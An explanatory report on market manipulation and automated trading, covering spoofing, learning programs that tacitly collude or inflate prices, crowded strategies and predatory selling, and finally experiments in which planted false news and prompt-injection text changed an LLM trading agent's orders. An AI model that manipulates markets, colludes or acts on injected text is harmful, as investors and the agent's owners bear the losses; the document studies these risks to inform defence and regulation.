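Navinder Sarao was a London trader of E-mini S&P 500 futures, contracts whose value follows the American share index. In 2015 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, accused him of spoofing the market for more than five years. According to its complaint, he had an off-the-shelf trading platform modified to place four to six very large sell orders at once. The program moved the orders with the market, keeping them visible to other traders but too far from the best price to be likely to execute. Other traders saw heavy selling, the price dipped, and Sarao traded on the dip. The CFTC said he had used the program on more than 400 days.

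He pleaded guilty in 2016 to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud. In January 2020 a judge in Chicago sentenced him to time served and a year of home confinement.

Sarao's part in the flash crash of 6 May 2010 is much less certain than his guilt. American share indices, already down on the day, fell a further 5% to 6% within minutes that afternoon and recovered almost as quickly. The first official explanation, a joint report that September by the staffs of the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission, did not mention him. It pointed to a mutual fund company that was selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, through an automated program. The program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. When fast traders began passing the contracts among themselves, volume rose, so the program sold faster into a falling market.

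Five years later the CFTC argued that Sarao had contributed to the crash. It alleged that for more than two hours before the steepest fall, his orders had applied close to $200 million of downward pressure and helped create an extreme imbalance in the order book. However, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin concluded in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction* (2016) that his orders were highly unlikely to have caused the crash, and blamed the prevailing market conditions together with the large sale.

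The timing favours the sceptics, though not decisively. By the CFTC's own account, Sarao switched the program off at about 2.40 pm in New York, and the market reached its low about five minutes later. Cancelled orders cannot push a price down, but his may already have discouraged buyers who would otherwise have been there when the fall began. Stronger evidence is that the mutual fund company's real sales were worth some twenty times as much as Sarao's false orders, and that he used the same program on hundreds of other days without a crash. He probably made the market a little weaker that afternoon, but is unlikely to have brought it down. Because he pleaded guilty, the government never had to prove a link to the crash at a trial.

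Sarao's victims were all the people and the many kinds of programs that traded on the false picture he created, and the case does not show that he deceived a machine-learning model. The large seller's program followed a fixed rule, and so did Sarao's, as far as the complaint describes it. The spoofing charge could not have covered the crash because Congress had not yet banned spoofing when it happened.

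### Spoofing traders that learn from the order book

A court record can show that someone placed false orders, but not what the price would have been without them. A researcher can find this out in a simulation by running the same market with and without the false orders, as Xintong Wang and Michael Wellman of the University of Michigan did in *Spoofing the Limit Order Book* (2017). Their simulated traders react to new orders, whereas the recorded order books that Goldblum and colleagues used to test optimised attacks do not.

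The market trades one security, whose underlying value drifts randomly but tends to return to an average. Each trader has a noisy estimate of that value and some private reason to buy or sell. Some traders ignore the order book and rely only on their own estimate. Others learn from the book how likely a bid at a price $p$ is to succeed. In simplified form, a buyer of this second type calculates

$$f(p) = \frac{A(p)}{A(p) + R(p)}$$

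where $A(p)$ counts evidence in favour (past bids at or below $p$ that traded, and offers to sell at or below $p$) and $R(p)$ counts bids at or above $p$ that failed. A buyer who values the security at $v$ then picks the bid with the largest expected gain, $(v - p)\,f(p)$.

Suppose a buyer values the security at 102. At a price of 99, the book shows 50 pieces of evidence that a bid would succeed and 10 failed bids, so $f(99)$ is 83% and the expected gain is 3 × 0.83, or 2.5. If a bid of 100 would succeed 95% of the time, its expected gain is only 1.9, so the buyer bids 99. A spoofer then adds bids for 200 units at 99 and leaves them unfilled. Once these count as failures, $f(99)$ drops to 50/260, or 19%, and the expected gain from bidding 99 drops to 0.58. The expected gain from bidding 100 is still 1.9, so the buyer now bids 100, even though nothing about the security has changed.

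The simulated spoofer buys, places large bids just behind the best one, and then sells at the higher price that results. The spoofing raised transaction prices and reduced the total gains from trade. Without a spoofer, the traders who learned from the order book had helped the market by bringing prices closer to the underlying value. Wang and Wellman then let all the traders choose their strategies again, this time knowing that a spoofer was present. Fewer chose to learn from the book, but in most versions of the market some still did, and could still be misled, because they gained more from the information than they lost to the occasional deception.

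Some adaptations reduced the damage from spoofing. In *Learning-Based Trading Strategies in the Face of Market Manipulation* (2020), Wang, Hoang and Wellman let the learning traders ignore orders at the price levels where a spoofer would most likely place them. This made the traders harder to fool and barely hurt their performance in honest markets. A second change let them use the whole order book but corrected their final bids for the bias in what they had learned, which improved results with or without a spoofer. In related work, they had the exchange hide the best few price levels so that false orders placed there misled nobody, but this also prevents honest traders from learning from those levels.

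These traders learn by counting, and the spoofer follows a script, so the results are better evidence about the logic of spoofing than about any modern trading model. A neural network might give false orders more or less weight. Detection also helps, because evading it makes a spoofer's orders less effective, but *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) cautions that more sophisticated forms of spoofing could still emerge.

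### Speculators that learn to hold back

In the cases so far, a person chose a strategy to exploit a program, but a learning program can also be the exploiter. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a market in which several programs receive private information about an asset's value and learn how aggressively to trade on it. The other participants are a market maker, traders who buy and sell at random, and long-term investors who ignore the information.

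The programs can earn more if they all trade less. Suppose two of them get information that a share priced at \$100 is worth \$110. Every 1,000 shares they buy between them raises the price by \$1, and both pay the final price. If each maximises its own profit, each buys about 3,333 shares, the price reaches \$106.67 and each earns about \$11,100. If each bought only 2,500, the price would stop at \$105 and each would earn \$12,500. But if one buys 2,500, the other can buy 3,750 and earn about \$14,100, which cuts the first one's profit to about \$9,400. Human cartels usually need an agreement, and some way to enforce it, to stop members from doing this.

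The programs used Q-learning, which keeps a table of how much each action $a$ is worth in each situation $s$. After every trade the program updates one entry:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\big[\pi + \rho \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the profit just made, $s'$ is the new situation, $\rho$ is the weight on future profits, and $\alpha$ determines how much one new experience changes the old estimate. The program usually picks the action with the highest value but sometimes tries another, though less often as training goes on.

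Dou and colleagues found that the programs earned more than traders competing with each other would, without any agreement or communication. This happened when random trading in the market was light or heavy, but not in between. Goldstein (2026) explains in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, a paper for a European Central Bank conference, that two different mechanisms produce this result.

When there is little random trading, the price shows whether a program has bought more than usual. In the example above, one program's extra purchases would push the price to \$106.25 instead of \$105. The programs learn that a price beyond some threshold sets off a period of aggressive trading that hurts them all, so they keep the price below it. In a noisy market, random buyers could just as well have caused a high price, so the threat of aggressive trading no longer restrains the programs.

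Heavy noise produces the second mechanism, which the researchers call "artificial stupidity". Suppose a program values aggressive trading at 8 and cautious trading at 5. If $\alpha$ is 0.1 and we ignore future profits, a single unlucky loss of 60 changes the first value to 0.9 × 8 − 6, or 1.2. The program switches to cautious trading and, since it rarely experiments by then, may never find out that the loss was bad luck. If a lucky result makes it value an action too highly, the error gets corrected, because the program repeats the action and discovers its true value. Lenders have a similar problem, since they rarely find out that an applicant they refused would have repaid. Fortune (2025) calls the resulting trading behaviour "dogmatic", as the bots kept trading conservatively even where bolder trades looked more profitable.

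In both cases, prices reflect less of the programs' information, and the market becomes less liquid, meaning it is harder to trade without moving the price. Nobody has deceived anyone, but the people who trade at the less accurate price bear the loss.

### Speculators that learn to inflate a price

The second project by the same three economists is closer to an attack, because the programs learn to exploit positive-feedback investors, also called momentum traders, who predictably buy after a price has risen and sell after it has fallen. Someone who anticipates these trades can profit from them.

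Say a share is worth \$100, and every 1,000 shares of net buying raises the price by \$1. Speculators buy 2,000 shares at an average cost of \$101, which lifts the price to \$102. Momentum traders then buy 1,500 shares for each dollar of that rise, or 3,000 shares, and the price reaches \$105. The speculators sell their 2,000 shares at an average of \$104, which lowers the price to \$103 and earns them a profit of \$6,000. If the price then returns to \$100, the momentum traders, who paid \$103.50 on average, have lost \$10,500.

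The speculators' profit depends on how strongly the followers react. If the followers bought only 100 shares for each dollar of the rise, the speculators would gain 20 cents a share, and trading costs could easily be that high.

De Long, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann showed in 1990 that rational speculators may amplify the price swings that positive-feedback traders cause. The new question is whether several programs can find such a scheme by themselves and carry it out together. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) models a market in which a few informed speculators trade alongside positive-feedback investors and arbitrageurs. The arbitrageurs would normally trade against a mispriced asset but have limited means to do so.

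Dou identifies two reasons why joint manipulation is harder to sustain than holding back. First, a speculator who agreed to the plan at the start no longer wants to follow it once the bubble is large. In the example, if two speculators each hold 1,000 shares at the top, the first to sell receives an average of \$104.50 a share and the second \$103.50, so both want to sell early. Second, the punishment for deserting is the loss of future profits, which are small when no large bubble has formed.

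Basic Q-learning, which only reacts to past results, did not produce these schemes. The researchers therefore gave the programs a planning module that lets them anticipate how a trade now will change the situations they face later. In the simulations, these programs learned to buy and unwind together, using a more complicated version of the price threshold that sustained collusion. In a typical path described by Goldstein, the asset's true value rises, the programs buy enough to push the price well above that value, and then they sell to the momentum traders as the price comes back. They can do the reverse after the value falls. The behaviour emerged when feedback trading was strong, which matches the arithmetic above.

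The model favours the manipulators by assuming that they are few, that arbitrageurs cannot trade enough to stop them, and that momentum traders remain exploitable. Real investors who kept losing money in this way might stop following price rises, as some of Wang and Wellman's traders stopped trusting the order book. *Is Rational Speculation in the Presence of Positive Feedback Traders Destabilizing* (2012) generalises the older model and includes an example in which rational speculation makes prices more stable instead. *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026) derives the amplification for learning programs on an automated exchange and finds tipping points and more than one state in which learning can settle. Whether programs end up inflating prices may therefore depend on where they start.

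Goldstein argues that such experiments carry over to real markets better than experiments on people do, because being in a laboratory does not in itself change how an algorithm behaves. A larger worry is that, as Goldstein also says, these algorithms learn from an environment made up of other algorithms, so their behaviour depends on who else is trading. A program trained against a handful of identical rivals and a fixed crowd of followers could learn something quite different on an exchange with thousands of participants.

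The risk that a trading program will learn to manipulate the market also depends on how the firm trains it. Mizuta (2020), in *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?*, points out that a program trained only on recorded prices cannot discover manipulation, because its orders never move those prices. Mizuta trained a program in a simulated market where its orders did move prices, and it learned that manipulation was profitable without being instructed to look for it. The risk is therefore greatest when a firm trains its program in such a simulation or lets it keep learning while it trades.

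### Jonathan Hall's warning and the evidence from live markets

Jonathan Hall is an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the financial system as a whole. In November 2026 he argued that autonomous AI trading agents could collude, amplify price swings and threaten liquidity (reported in Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). The simulations by Dou, Goldstein and Ji give some support to each of these concerns. *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* adds a theoretical result on liquidity, which is that market makers withdraw past a certain threshold and do not return as soon as conditions recover to the point at which they left.

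In his May 2024 speech *Monsters in the deep?*, Hall discussed how AI models might endanger financial stability. In April 2025 the committee warned that bots might learn that volatility is profitable and act to cause it, according to Gizmodo's *Autonomous AI Could Wreak Havoc on Stock Market, Bank of England Warns*. Hall's warnings concern what could happen, and in October 2025 he told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that time, according to Commons, in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*.

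The danger may not be close, mainly because few firms seem to let such programs trade. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026) reports that Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank, said in mid-2026 that trading firms were using autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. Her remark helps in judging how soon Hall's scenario might happen, but not whether his reasoning is right.

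Nobody has shown a learning program manipulating a live market of its own accord, but hardly anyone is able to check. Goldstein notes that researchers have no data on which traders use which algorithms. Prices that rise too far and then fall back could come from colluding programs, excited investors or news that turned out to be wrong.

The law would be hard to apply even to a proven case. The American definition of spoofing depends on intent, and regulators have traditionally looked for communication or intent before they treat traders as a cartel. The simulated programs had neither. Their developers wanted a profit, as every trading firm does, and the programs found their strategies by trial and error. Goldstein concludes that the rules may need to change for markets in which algorithms trade. A test based on the effect of orders, like the one in the European regulation, would be easier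 to apply to a program. But a regulator would still have to decide how much of a price move one trader's orders had caused, and experts still disagree about that in Sarao's case.

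## Exploiting strategies that many firms share

Larsen and Veiby had to work out how one program behaved before they could trade against it. A trader can know much less about any single firm and still profit from a crowded strategy, in which many firms hold similar positions and would have to sell together. The selling can start without an attack, for example when a fund sells because its clients want their money back. The lower price then causes losses at every other fund with the same holdings. A trader who knows that many firms share these positions can sell before they do, or deliberately trigger the selling.

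### How firms come to hold the same assets

Firms that train similar models on similar data tend to make the same mistakes. Meng and Chen (2026), in *AI-Driven Alpha Decay*, a paper from New York University, describe the signal that an AI-using investor $i$ receives as

$$x_i = f + \rho\,\eta + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\nu_i$$

$f$ is the real pattern in prices, $\eta$ is an error that all the models share, $\nu_i$ is the error specific to investor $i$'s model, and $\rho$ determines how much of the error is shared. Suppose 100 funds use models with a typical error of 1. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel, and the average across the funds is off by about 0.1. If $\rho$ is 0.6, the value Meng and Chen use, the average is off by about 0.61. Each model is equally accurate in both cases, but when errors are shared, the funds together buy far too much of the assets that their models overvalue.

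Shared risk limits can make firms sell together even when their forecasts differ. Suppose several funds each allow themselves to lose \$10 million on a typical day. When their assets move by 1% a day, each fund can hold \$1 billion. If the typical move rises to 1.5%, each can hold only \$667 million, so every fund at its limit has to sell a third of its holdings. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026), a paper on automated investment advice, acknowledges that this problem is much older than today's AI. Wong (2025), in a presentation published by the European Central Bank, describes a newer version in which similar AI models advise many fund managers to sell at the same moment.

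Firms can also be more alike than their everyday trading suggests. *Algorithmic Intermediation and the International Transmission of U.S. Monetary Policy* (2026) summarises work by Qiu and Han (2026), who argue that models with similar internal descriptions of the market can make different forecasts in calm times, but that their forecasts differ much less under stress. If so, a supervisor who compared only forecasts from calm times would underestimate how alike the firms are.

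### Twenty funds and one forced sale

Suppose twenty funds each hold \$500 million of the same assets, funded by \$100 million of equity (their investors' own money) and \$400 million of borrowing. Each fund's leverage, which is its assets divided by its equity, is therefore five. One fund has to sell all \$500 million of its assets, which lowers their price by 1%.

Each of the other 19 funds loses \$5 million. Its assets are now worth \$495 million and its equity is \$95 million, so its leverage has risen to 5.2. To return to a leverage of five, it must sell \$20 million of assets, leaving \$475 million. Together the 19 funds sell \$380 million, which lowers the price by another 0.76% and causes a further round of losses and sales.

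If every round is 0.76 times the size of the one before, the total fall is

$$1\% \times (1 + 0.76 + 0.76^2 + \dots) = \frac{1\%}{1 - 0.76} \approx 4.2\%$$

More generally, with $n$ other funds, leverage $L$ and a price fall of $h$ when one fund sells its entire position, each round is $k = n(L-1)h$ times the last, and the multiplier is $1/(1-k)$. With only four other funds, $k$ is 0.16 and the multiplier is about 1.2. With 25 others, $k$ reaches 1, so the rounds stop shrinking and their total has no finite limit.

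The formula somewhat overstates the fall, because the funds have less left to sell in each round. Recalculating their holdings for each round gives a fall of about 3.4%. By then each of the 19 funds has lost about 16% of its equity, although nothing has happened to the businesses behind the assets. The example leaves out buyers looking for bargains, who would make the fall smaller, and nervous lenders demanding lower leverage, who would make it larger.

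An outside trader could set off the same process on purpose. Suppose all twenty funds are healthy, and the trader sells \$500 million of the assets short, which means borrowing them, selling them and hoping to buy them back for less. The trader's sale lowers the price by 1%, and the funds' forced sales take the total fall to about 3.8%. The trader sells at an average of 0.5% below the starting price. If the funds don't start buying again during the recovery, the trader can buy the assets back at an average of 3.3% below the starting price, for a profit of about \$14 million before costs.

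With four funds in the market instead of twenty, the same trade earns less than \$1 million. With none, it earns nothing, because buying back raises the price as much as selling lowered it. The profit comes from the funds' selling, so the outsider has to be right about how much they have borrowed and how quickly they will sell. The trade isn't spoofing, because the orders are real, and it doesn't require any model to make a wrong forecast.

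### Selling ahead of a fund in trouble

Brunnermeier and Pedersen (2005), in *Predatory Trading*, analysed what rivals do when they know that a large trader must sell. In their model, the price depends on how much of the asset the large traders hold between them:

$$p = \mu - \lambda\,(S - X)$$

Here $\mu$ is the asset's expected final value, $S$ is the total number of shares and $X$ is the number that large traders hold. Long-term investors, such as pension funds, hold the rest and will buy more only at a lower price, and $\lambda$ measures how much lower.

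Suppose the price is \$100 and falls by \$1 for every million shares the large traders sell. A distressed fund and a rival each hold 10 million shares. If the rival does nothing, the distressed fund's sale lowers the price to \$90, and the fund receives \$95 a share on average, or \$950 million. If the rival sells its own 10 million shares at the same time and the same speed, the price falls to \$80 and both receive \$90 a share on average, so the distressed fund raises only \$900 million. The rival then buys its shares back as the price recovers from \$80 to \$90, paying \$85 on average, and ends with the shares it started with and \$50 million in cash.

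Brunnermeier and Pedersen therefore distinguish three values for a large position. In this example, the paper value is \$1 billion, an orderly, secret sale would raise \$950 million, and a sale targeted by predatory traders would raise \$900 million. A risk manager who estimates selling costs from ordinary days will underestimate them in a crisis.

Predation is profitable when the market is illiquid and the distressed position is large compared with what other traders can afford to buy. It is most intense when there are few predators, probably because more of them would compete to buy back first, which would end the price fall sooner. Predators can also cause the distress they profit from. Their selling may push a solvent fund past its limits, and that fund's sales may then bring down other funds.

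The model assumes that the large traders find out who is in distress. In practice, lenders and trading partners are the most likely to know, which gives hedge funds a reason to reveal little about their positions. Brunnermeier and Pedersen's evidence that predation happens is mostly anecdotal. They quote a *Business Week* allegation that trading partners of Long-Term Capital Management, the hedge fund that nearly collapsed in 1998, sold the assets they knew the fund had to sell. They also cite Cai (2002), which found that floor traders in Chicago had exploited knowledge of the fund's positions in Treasury bond futures.

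An example from the 1987 stock market crash is closer to an attack on an algorithm. Many institutions at the time used portfolio insurance, a strategy of selling shares mechanically as prices fall. The official Brady Report found that the prospect of this selling encouraged aggressive traders to sell first, and that their sales set off more selling by the portfolio insurers. Those traders needed to know only the rule and roughly how much money was managed under it.

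### What happened to quantitative funds in August 2007

In the second week of August 2007, some of the most successful quantitative share-trading funds reported record losses. Most bought the shares their models favoured and sold short the ones they didn't, so that market-wide movements would roughly cancel out. *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2008) cites press reports that a Goldman Sachs fund lost more than 30% in a week. According to the same reports, one Highbridge fund was down 18% for the month by 8 August, and a key Renaissance Technologies fund was down 8.7%.

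An earlier Khandani and Lo paper with the same main title quotes Goldman's chief financial officer describing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Under the bell curve that many risk models assume, even one such day would not be expected in the life of the universe. The models had probably failed to account for how many firms were using similar strategies. Rothman, an analyst, wrote at the time that the models were not calibrated for quantitative managers "becoming our own asset class".

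Khandani and Lo could not see the funds' holdings, so they simulated similar portfolios. They ranked large and medium-sized American companies by five well-known measures, and for each measure they simulated buying some shares and selling others short. Three of the measures were of value, comparing a company's book value, earnings or cash flow with its share price. The other two were of momentum, based on recent growth in price or earnings. In July the value portfolios steadily lost money while the momentum portfolios gained, which is consistent with one or more large funds gradually selling off their positions.

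They also used about 805 million recorded trades to simulate a simple market-making strategy. It buys shares that have just fallen relative to the rest and sells those that have just risen, expecting the gap to close. The strategy made money before and after the week of 6 August but lost heavily during it. This pattern is consistent with some funds having to keep selling, since shares that had already fallen would fall further after the strategy bought them.

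Khandani and Lo found a short burst of forced selling on 1 August, between 10.45 and 11.30 am, and a longer one on 6 August, from the market's opening until 1 pm. They infer that market makers began to withdraw on 8 August, leaving fewer buyers. On 10 August the strategies recovered sharply.

A simple strategy from published research lost money in the same week as secretive funds. This is good evidence of crowding, because it is hard to explain unless many funds held similar positions. The quick recovery also suggests that forced sales, rather than bad news about the companies, had moved the prices.

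Khandani and Lo think the first seller was probably a fund or bank trading desk that had to raise cash or reduce risk, perhaps after losses in unrelated markets. Such a sale would be enough to start the fall, so the fall and fast recovery aren't evidence of an attacker. Predatory traders may still have joined in, since their selling and buying back would produce the same pattern, and the trade records don't name the traders. Khandani and Lo describe their hypotheses as speculative and based on indirect evidence.

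### Later losses

More recent episodes show the same pattern less clearly. Meng and Chen point to February 2018, when programs that profited from calm markets all closed their positions and the VIX volatility index rose from 17 to 50 in two days. They also cite August 2024, when Japan's Nikkei 225 index fell 12.4% in one day after a modest interest-rate change. They blame algorithms that were closing "carry trades", in which investors borrow cheaply in one currency to buy assets in another. But people have made carry trades by hand for decades, so although the fall shows that many investors held the same trade, it is weak evidence that algorithms were responsible.

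In June and July 2025, many quantitative share-trading funds lost money over several weeks while American share indices rose. The usual explanation was a rally in the shares of weak companies that the funds had sold short. Crowding can make such a rally worse, because a fund that buys back shares to limit its losses pushes up the price for every other fund with the same short position. But ordinary forecasting errors can also cause a slow run of losses, so the 2025 losses are weaker evidence of forced trading than the sudden losses and recovery of 2007.

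### Do firms that use AI hold more similar portfolios?

Press coverage of the New York University research, such as Wang's *AI race may cut trading edges from 7 years to 18 months*, has focused on the claim that a profitable trading signal used to last for years and now loses half its value in 18 months. The research consists of two papers by the same authors, and only one of them measures how similar real portfolios are.

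That paper is Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*. It uses Form 13F filings, in which large American investment managers list their shareholdings every quarter. The full set for 2013 to 2024 contains 99.5 million holdings from 10,957 managers. The measure of similarity is

$$S_{ij} = \frac{w_i \cdot w_j}{\|w_i\|\,\|w_j\|}$$

where $w_i$ lists the share of manager $i$'s portfolio in each stock. Two managers with identical portfolios score 1, and two with no stock in common score 0. If each splits its money equally between two stocks and they have one stock in common, they score 0.5.

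Among managers with at least \$500 million, average similarity rose 12%, from 0.089 before late 2016 to 0.100 between then and 2022. The overlap between managers' ten largest holdings rose from 38% to 52%. These averages include managers whether or not they used AI.

To track the spread of AI, Meng and Chen counted regulatory filings that mention it. The number containing "artificial intelligence" rose from 196 in 2013 to 3,753 in 2018. They searched all kinds of filings, including those of companies that don't manage investments, and a company can mention AI without using it.

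The study reports a correlation of 0.55 between yearly mentions and similarity, with a probability below 1% that it arose by chance. But the period has only ten to twelve yearly observations, which would put that probability between about 6% and 10%. Almost anything else that grew during those years would also correlate with similarity. For example, index funds expanded, and a few technology companies came to make up much more of the stock market. Both changes could make portfolios more alike even without AI models.

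Managers may also converge by buying shares in AI companies. Actively managed equity funds have raised the portion of their portfolios in AI-related companies from 9% to 14% since 2023, according to *Artificial intelligence in EU investment funds* (2025), a report by the European Union's securities regulator, ESMA.

Meng and Chen use an instrumental variable to test whether AI causes the similarity. Such a variable changes a manager's use of AI but can affect similarity only through that use. Theirs is the share of a manager's 2013–2015 portfolio invested in the 50 most widely held securities, multiplied by the average similarity of all the other managers' portfolios. They find that AI use makes pairs of managers more alike.

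The instrument is a poor fit for the question, because both numbers measure how conventional portfolios are and neither measures technology. If a manager already owned popular stocks, their portfolio would probably have become more like others as those converged, with or without AI. Meng and Chen recognise that the first number may partly reflect index-tracking, so they repeat the test on managers with no index-tracking holdings. This makes index-tracking a less likely explanation but doesn't rule out a shared taste for popular stocks. The filings show that portfolios have become somewhat more similar, but not that AI is the reason.

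*AI-Driven Alpha Decay* reports larger increases in portfolio similarity, of 42% overall, 58% among AI users and 19% among other managers. These figures come from simulated portfolios, adjusted to resemble the filings. The simulation assumes that AI users receive related signals, so it cannot test whether they do. Its average similarity, which rises from 0.21 to 0.30, is also more than twice the level in the real filings. Meng and Chen acknowledge that their evidence relies on calibrated simulations and doesn't directly establish cause.

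The 18-month figure has a similar problem. The time a signal takes to lose half its value is

$$h = \frac{\ln 2}{\theta + \delta}$$

where $\theta$ is the natural monthly rate of decay and $\delta$ is the extra decay from AI trading. Without AI, $\theta$ is 0.012 and $h$ is about 58 months. Meng and Chen take the current value of 18 months from estimates of how fast recent signals have faded, and work backwards to get a $\delta$ of about 0.027. The model therefore didn't predict the 18 months. It also attributes the whole change to AI, although cheaper trading and the publication of successful strategies could have contributed.

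The filings have limits too. Poleg, who tracks the same 14 large managers over time on a personal website, notes that similarity rises faster among the current top 50, partly because index-oriented managers have joined that group. The filings also omit short positions, which made up half of the strategy at the funds that suffered in August 2007. An attacker or supervisor who read only these filings would therefore miss much of the overlap between funds.

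### Where models make traders differ

Competition gives firms a reason to avoid each other's strategies, since a forecast that everyone has is worth little. Meng and Chen argue that firms still use similar strategies because the best data are available to everyone, proven methods are safer for a manager's career, and AI helps firms copy new ideas quickly. These arguments are plausible, but how much each factor affects real firms has to be measured.

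Models can produce different results even when they use the same public information. In July 2007, Khandani and Lo's value and momentum portfolios moved in opposite directions, so a fund using one approach could have gained while a fund using the other lost. Such differences give some protection against crowding, but a firm that uses both approaches can still spread losses between them by selling everything at once.

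*FIFAI II*, a report by Canada's banking supervisor, OSFI, on an October 2025 workshop, says that Canadian institutions' in-house trading models should help limit herding. Some participants added that existing controls also make herding less likely. These are opinions, partly from firms with an interest in the answer. The report also warns that models trained on similar data could make markets more volatile.

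*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* cites a 2019 study by D'Acunto and colleagues showing that automated advice helps many investors to diversify. Someone who replaces three shares with a broad fund is safer. But if thousands of people make the same change, their portfolios become more alike, and they may all receive the same advice in a crisis.

There is also some evidence that AI users differ less from each other under stress. In the filings, Meng and Chen found that the spread of returns among managers who didn't use AI was 41% wider in stressed periods than in calm ones. Among AI users it was only 8% wider, which could easily be chance. This is weak evidence because it rests on quarterly data and very few crises. *Algorithmic Intermediation and the International Transmission of U.S. Monetary Policy* doesn't settle the matter either, because in its theoretical model wider use of AI raises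 risk in some market conditions and lowers it in others.

### The Bank of England's tests of herding

Simulations let researchers vary how similar traders are, which they can't do in a real market. In a letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee dated 1 April, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026) says the Bank of England is developing such simulations with counterparts abroad. The Bank wants to learn when AI trading agents would herd and make a sell-off worse. The letter reports no results.

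The Bank may also test whether changing the agents' goals would reduce herding. The twenty-fund example suggests it could. If each fund had to sell only \$10 million after the first loss instead of \$20 million, the multiplier would drop from 4.2 to 1.6. An agent that considers only its own fund's risk has no reason to sell less, because most of the harm from its selling falls on others.

According to *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, Ross and colleagues (2026) found that language models traded in correlated ways in a single-asset market, leaving a level of risk that diversification couldn't remove. The paper extends this kind of market model to several assets and tests ways to keep automated advisers from making their clients sell at the same time.

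In any such simulation, twenty copies of one model will probably react alike to a price fall or a single false headline because they are the same program. A realistic test of herding therefore needs the mix of models, data and borrowing that firms use.

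## False news and hidden text aimed at models that read

On 23 April 2013, hackers calling themselves the Syrian Electronic Army took over the Associated Press news agency's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. Within three minutes, the companies in the S&P 500 index had lost an estimated \$136 billion in market value, or about 1%. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) takes the figure from press reports. The agency and the White House quickly denied the story, and prices recovered within minutes. Most of this loss was therefore a temporary fall in the value of shares that nobody sold, but people who sold during the dip lost money to those who bought from them.

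Given the speed of the fall, trading programs probably did much of the selling, but Wang and Saxena know of no published estimate of how many had read the tweet. A program that follows prices would have sold simply because the market was falling. The episode is good evidence that false news can move a whole market for a few minutes, but weak evidence about how easily text deceives a program. The hackers also needed control of a trusted news account, which few attackers can get.

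### Trading agents for private investors

An LLM trading agent is a program that uses a large language model to read market data and text and decide what to trade. Private investors can now use one through an ordinary broker. In 2026 the American broker Robinhood opened a test service that lets customers connect other companies' agents to their accounts, where the agents can place orders. Wang and Saxena report that Interactive Brokers and Public.com have followed, and that American lawmakers have begun asking the Securities and Exchange Commission how it will supervise such trading.

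These services may give customers different amounts of control. In its announcement, Interactive Brokers describes its version as "controlled by the client". A customer who has to confirm each order can stop a bad one, but an agent that trades unaided has no such check. If the agent also reads social media, an attacker may need only an ordinary account there, not a hijacked news agency.

### False evidence and false instructions

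A trading agent $\pi$ turns market data $m$ and text $x$ into an order. An attacker who can add some text $a$ to what the agent reads succeeds if the order changes:

$$\pi(m,\, x \oplus a) \neq \pi(m,\, x)$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means that the agent reads both texts together. In prompt injection, the attacker tries to use $a$ to replace the owner's instructions to the agent, for example by disguising $a$ as a message from the agent's operator.

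In information injection, the attacker supplies false news or data $a$ and does not change the model's instructions. If an owner tells an agent to sell on serious bad news and it sells after reading an invented report of fraud, it has followed its instructions exactly. A filter that looks for hidden commands will miss the report because it contains none. A false income on a loan application works the same way, because the model treats it as evidence.

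### Fifteen stocks and 10,000 decisions

Wang and Saxena built a small trading agent around a single call to GPT-4o-mini, a low-cost model that OpenAI released in 2024. They instructed it to follow price trends, hold one position at a time and use the news. For each of 15 American stocks, the agent receives recent prices and technical indicators, its current position, its buying power and news. It answers buy, sell or hold, with a number of shares.

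The researchers recorded the agent's decision on ordinary news, added one planted item, and ran the agent ten more times. They counted an attack as successful if the action or the number of shares changed. When they repeated the question 150 times without a planted item, the decision never changed, so random variation in the model's answers does not explain the results.

| Planted text | Decisions changed |
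|---|---|
| A single false fact | 79.1% |
| Invented technical indicators | 64.8% |
| One claim attributed to several sources | 61.6% |
| A few selected indicators presented as sufficient | 52.5% |
| A claim about market mood, without facts | 50.7% |
| All false information | 61.7% |
| Prompt injection | 13.8% |

These figures come from 3,750 runs with false information and 3,000 with prompt injection. Further tests bring the total to about 10,000 decisions. Two of the false facts changed the decision on all 15 stocks in every run. Fifteen is a small sample, and Wang and Saxena calculate that the true share of stocks on which these two attacks work could be as low as 78%.

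The 14% figure for prompt injection probably understates the danger. A quarter of the attempts tried to misuse the agent's tools, but this agent had none. Excluding those attempts, the figure is 16%. The rest were simple, fixed texts not tailored to this agent, so a more skilled attacker might do better.

Na, Wang and colleagues (2026) found no such gap in *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, where they attacked a team of agents built on the larger GPT-4.1 model. Hidden instructions in social-media posts changed 24% to 30% of decisions to the one the attacker wanted, compared with 19% to 22% for fabricated news. The difference could be due to chance, and the two attacks used different channels. Still, it is too early to conclude that trading agents resist prompt injection.

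### Credibility, direction and timing

Small changes in wording could make a planted report fail. One report of a chief executive's arrest changed the agent's decision every time, but it never did after Wang and Saxena removed either the words that suggested a source or the words that made it sound urgent. They conclude that the agent responds more to signs of credibility than to the claim itself.

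That conclusion rests on very little data. Each version ran five times on a single stock, and the drop from 100% to zero occurred with this one report. The removed words also included a mention of a trading halt, which is itself a reason to expect bad news. Marking a report as unconfirmed had a weaker effect, cutting success by 60% to 80%.

Deleting such cues from the news would not be a useful defence, because genuine breaking news contains them too. A true report of an arrest and a false one can be identical, so a filter needs evidence from outside the text to distinguish them, such as a company filing or a second source that did not copy the first.

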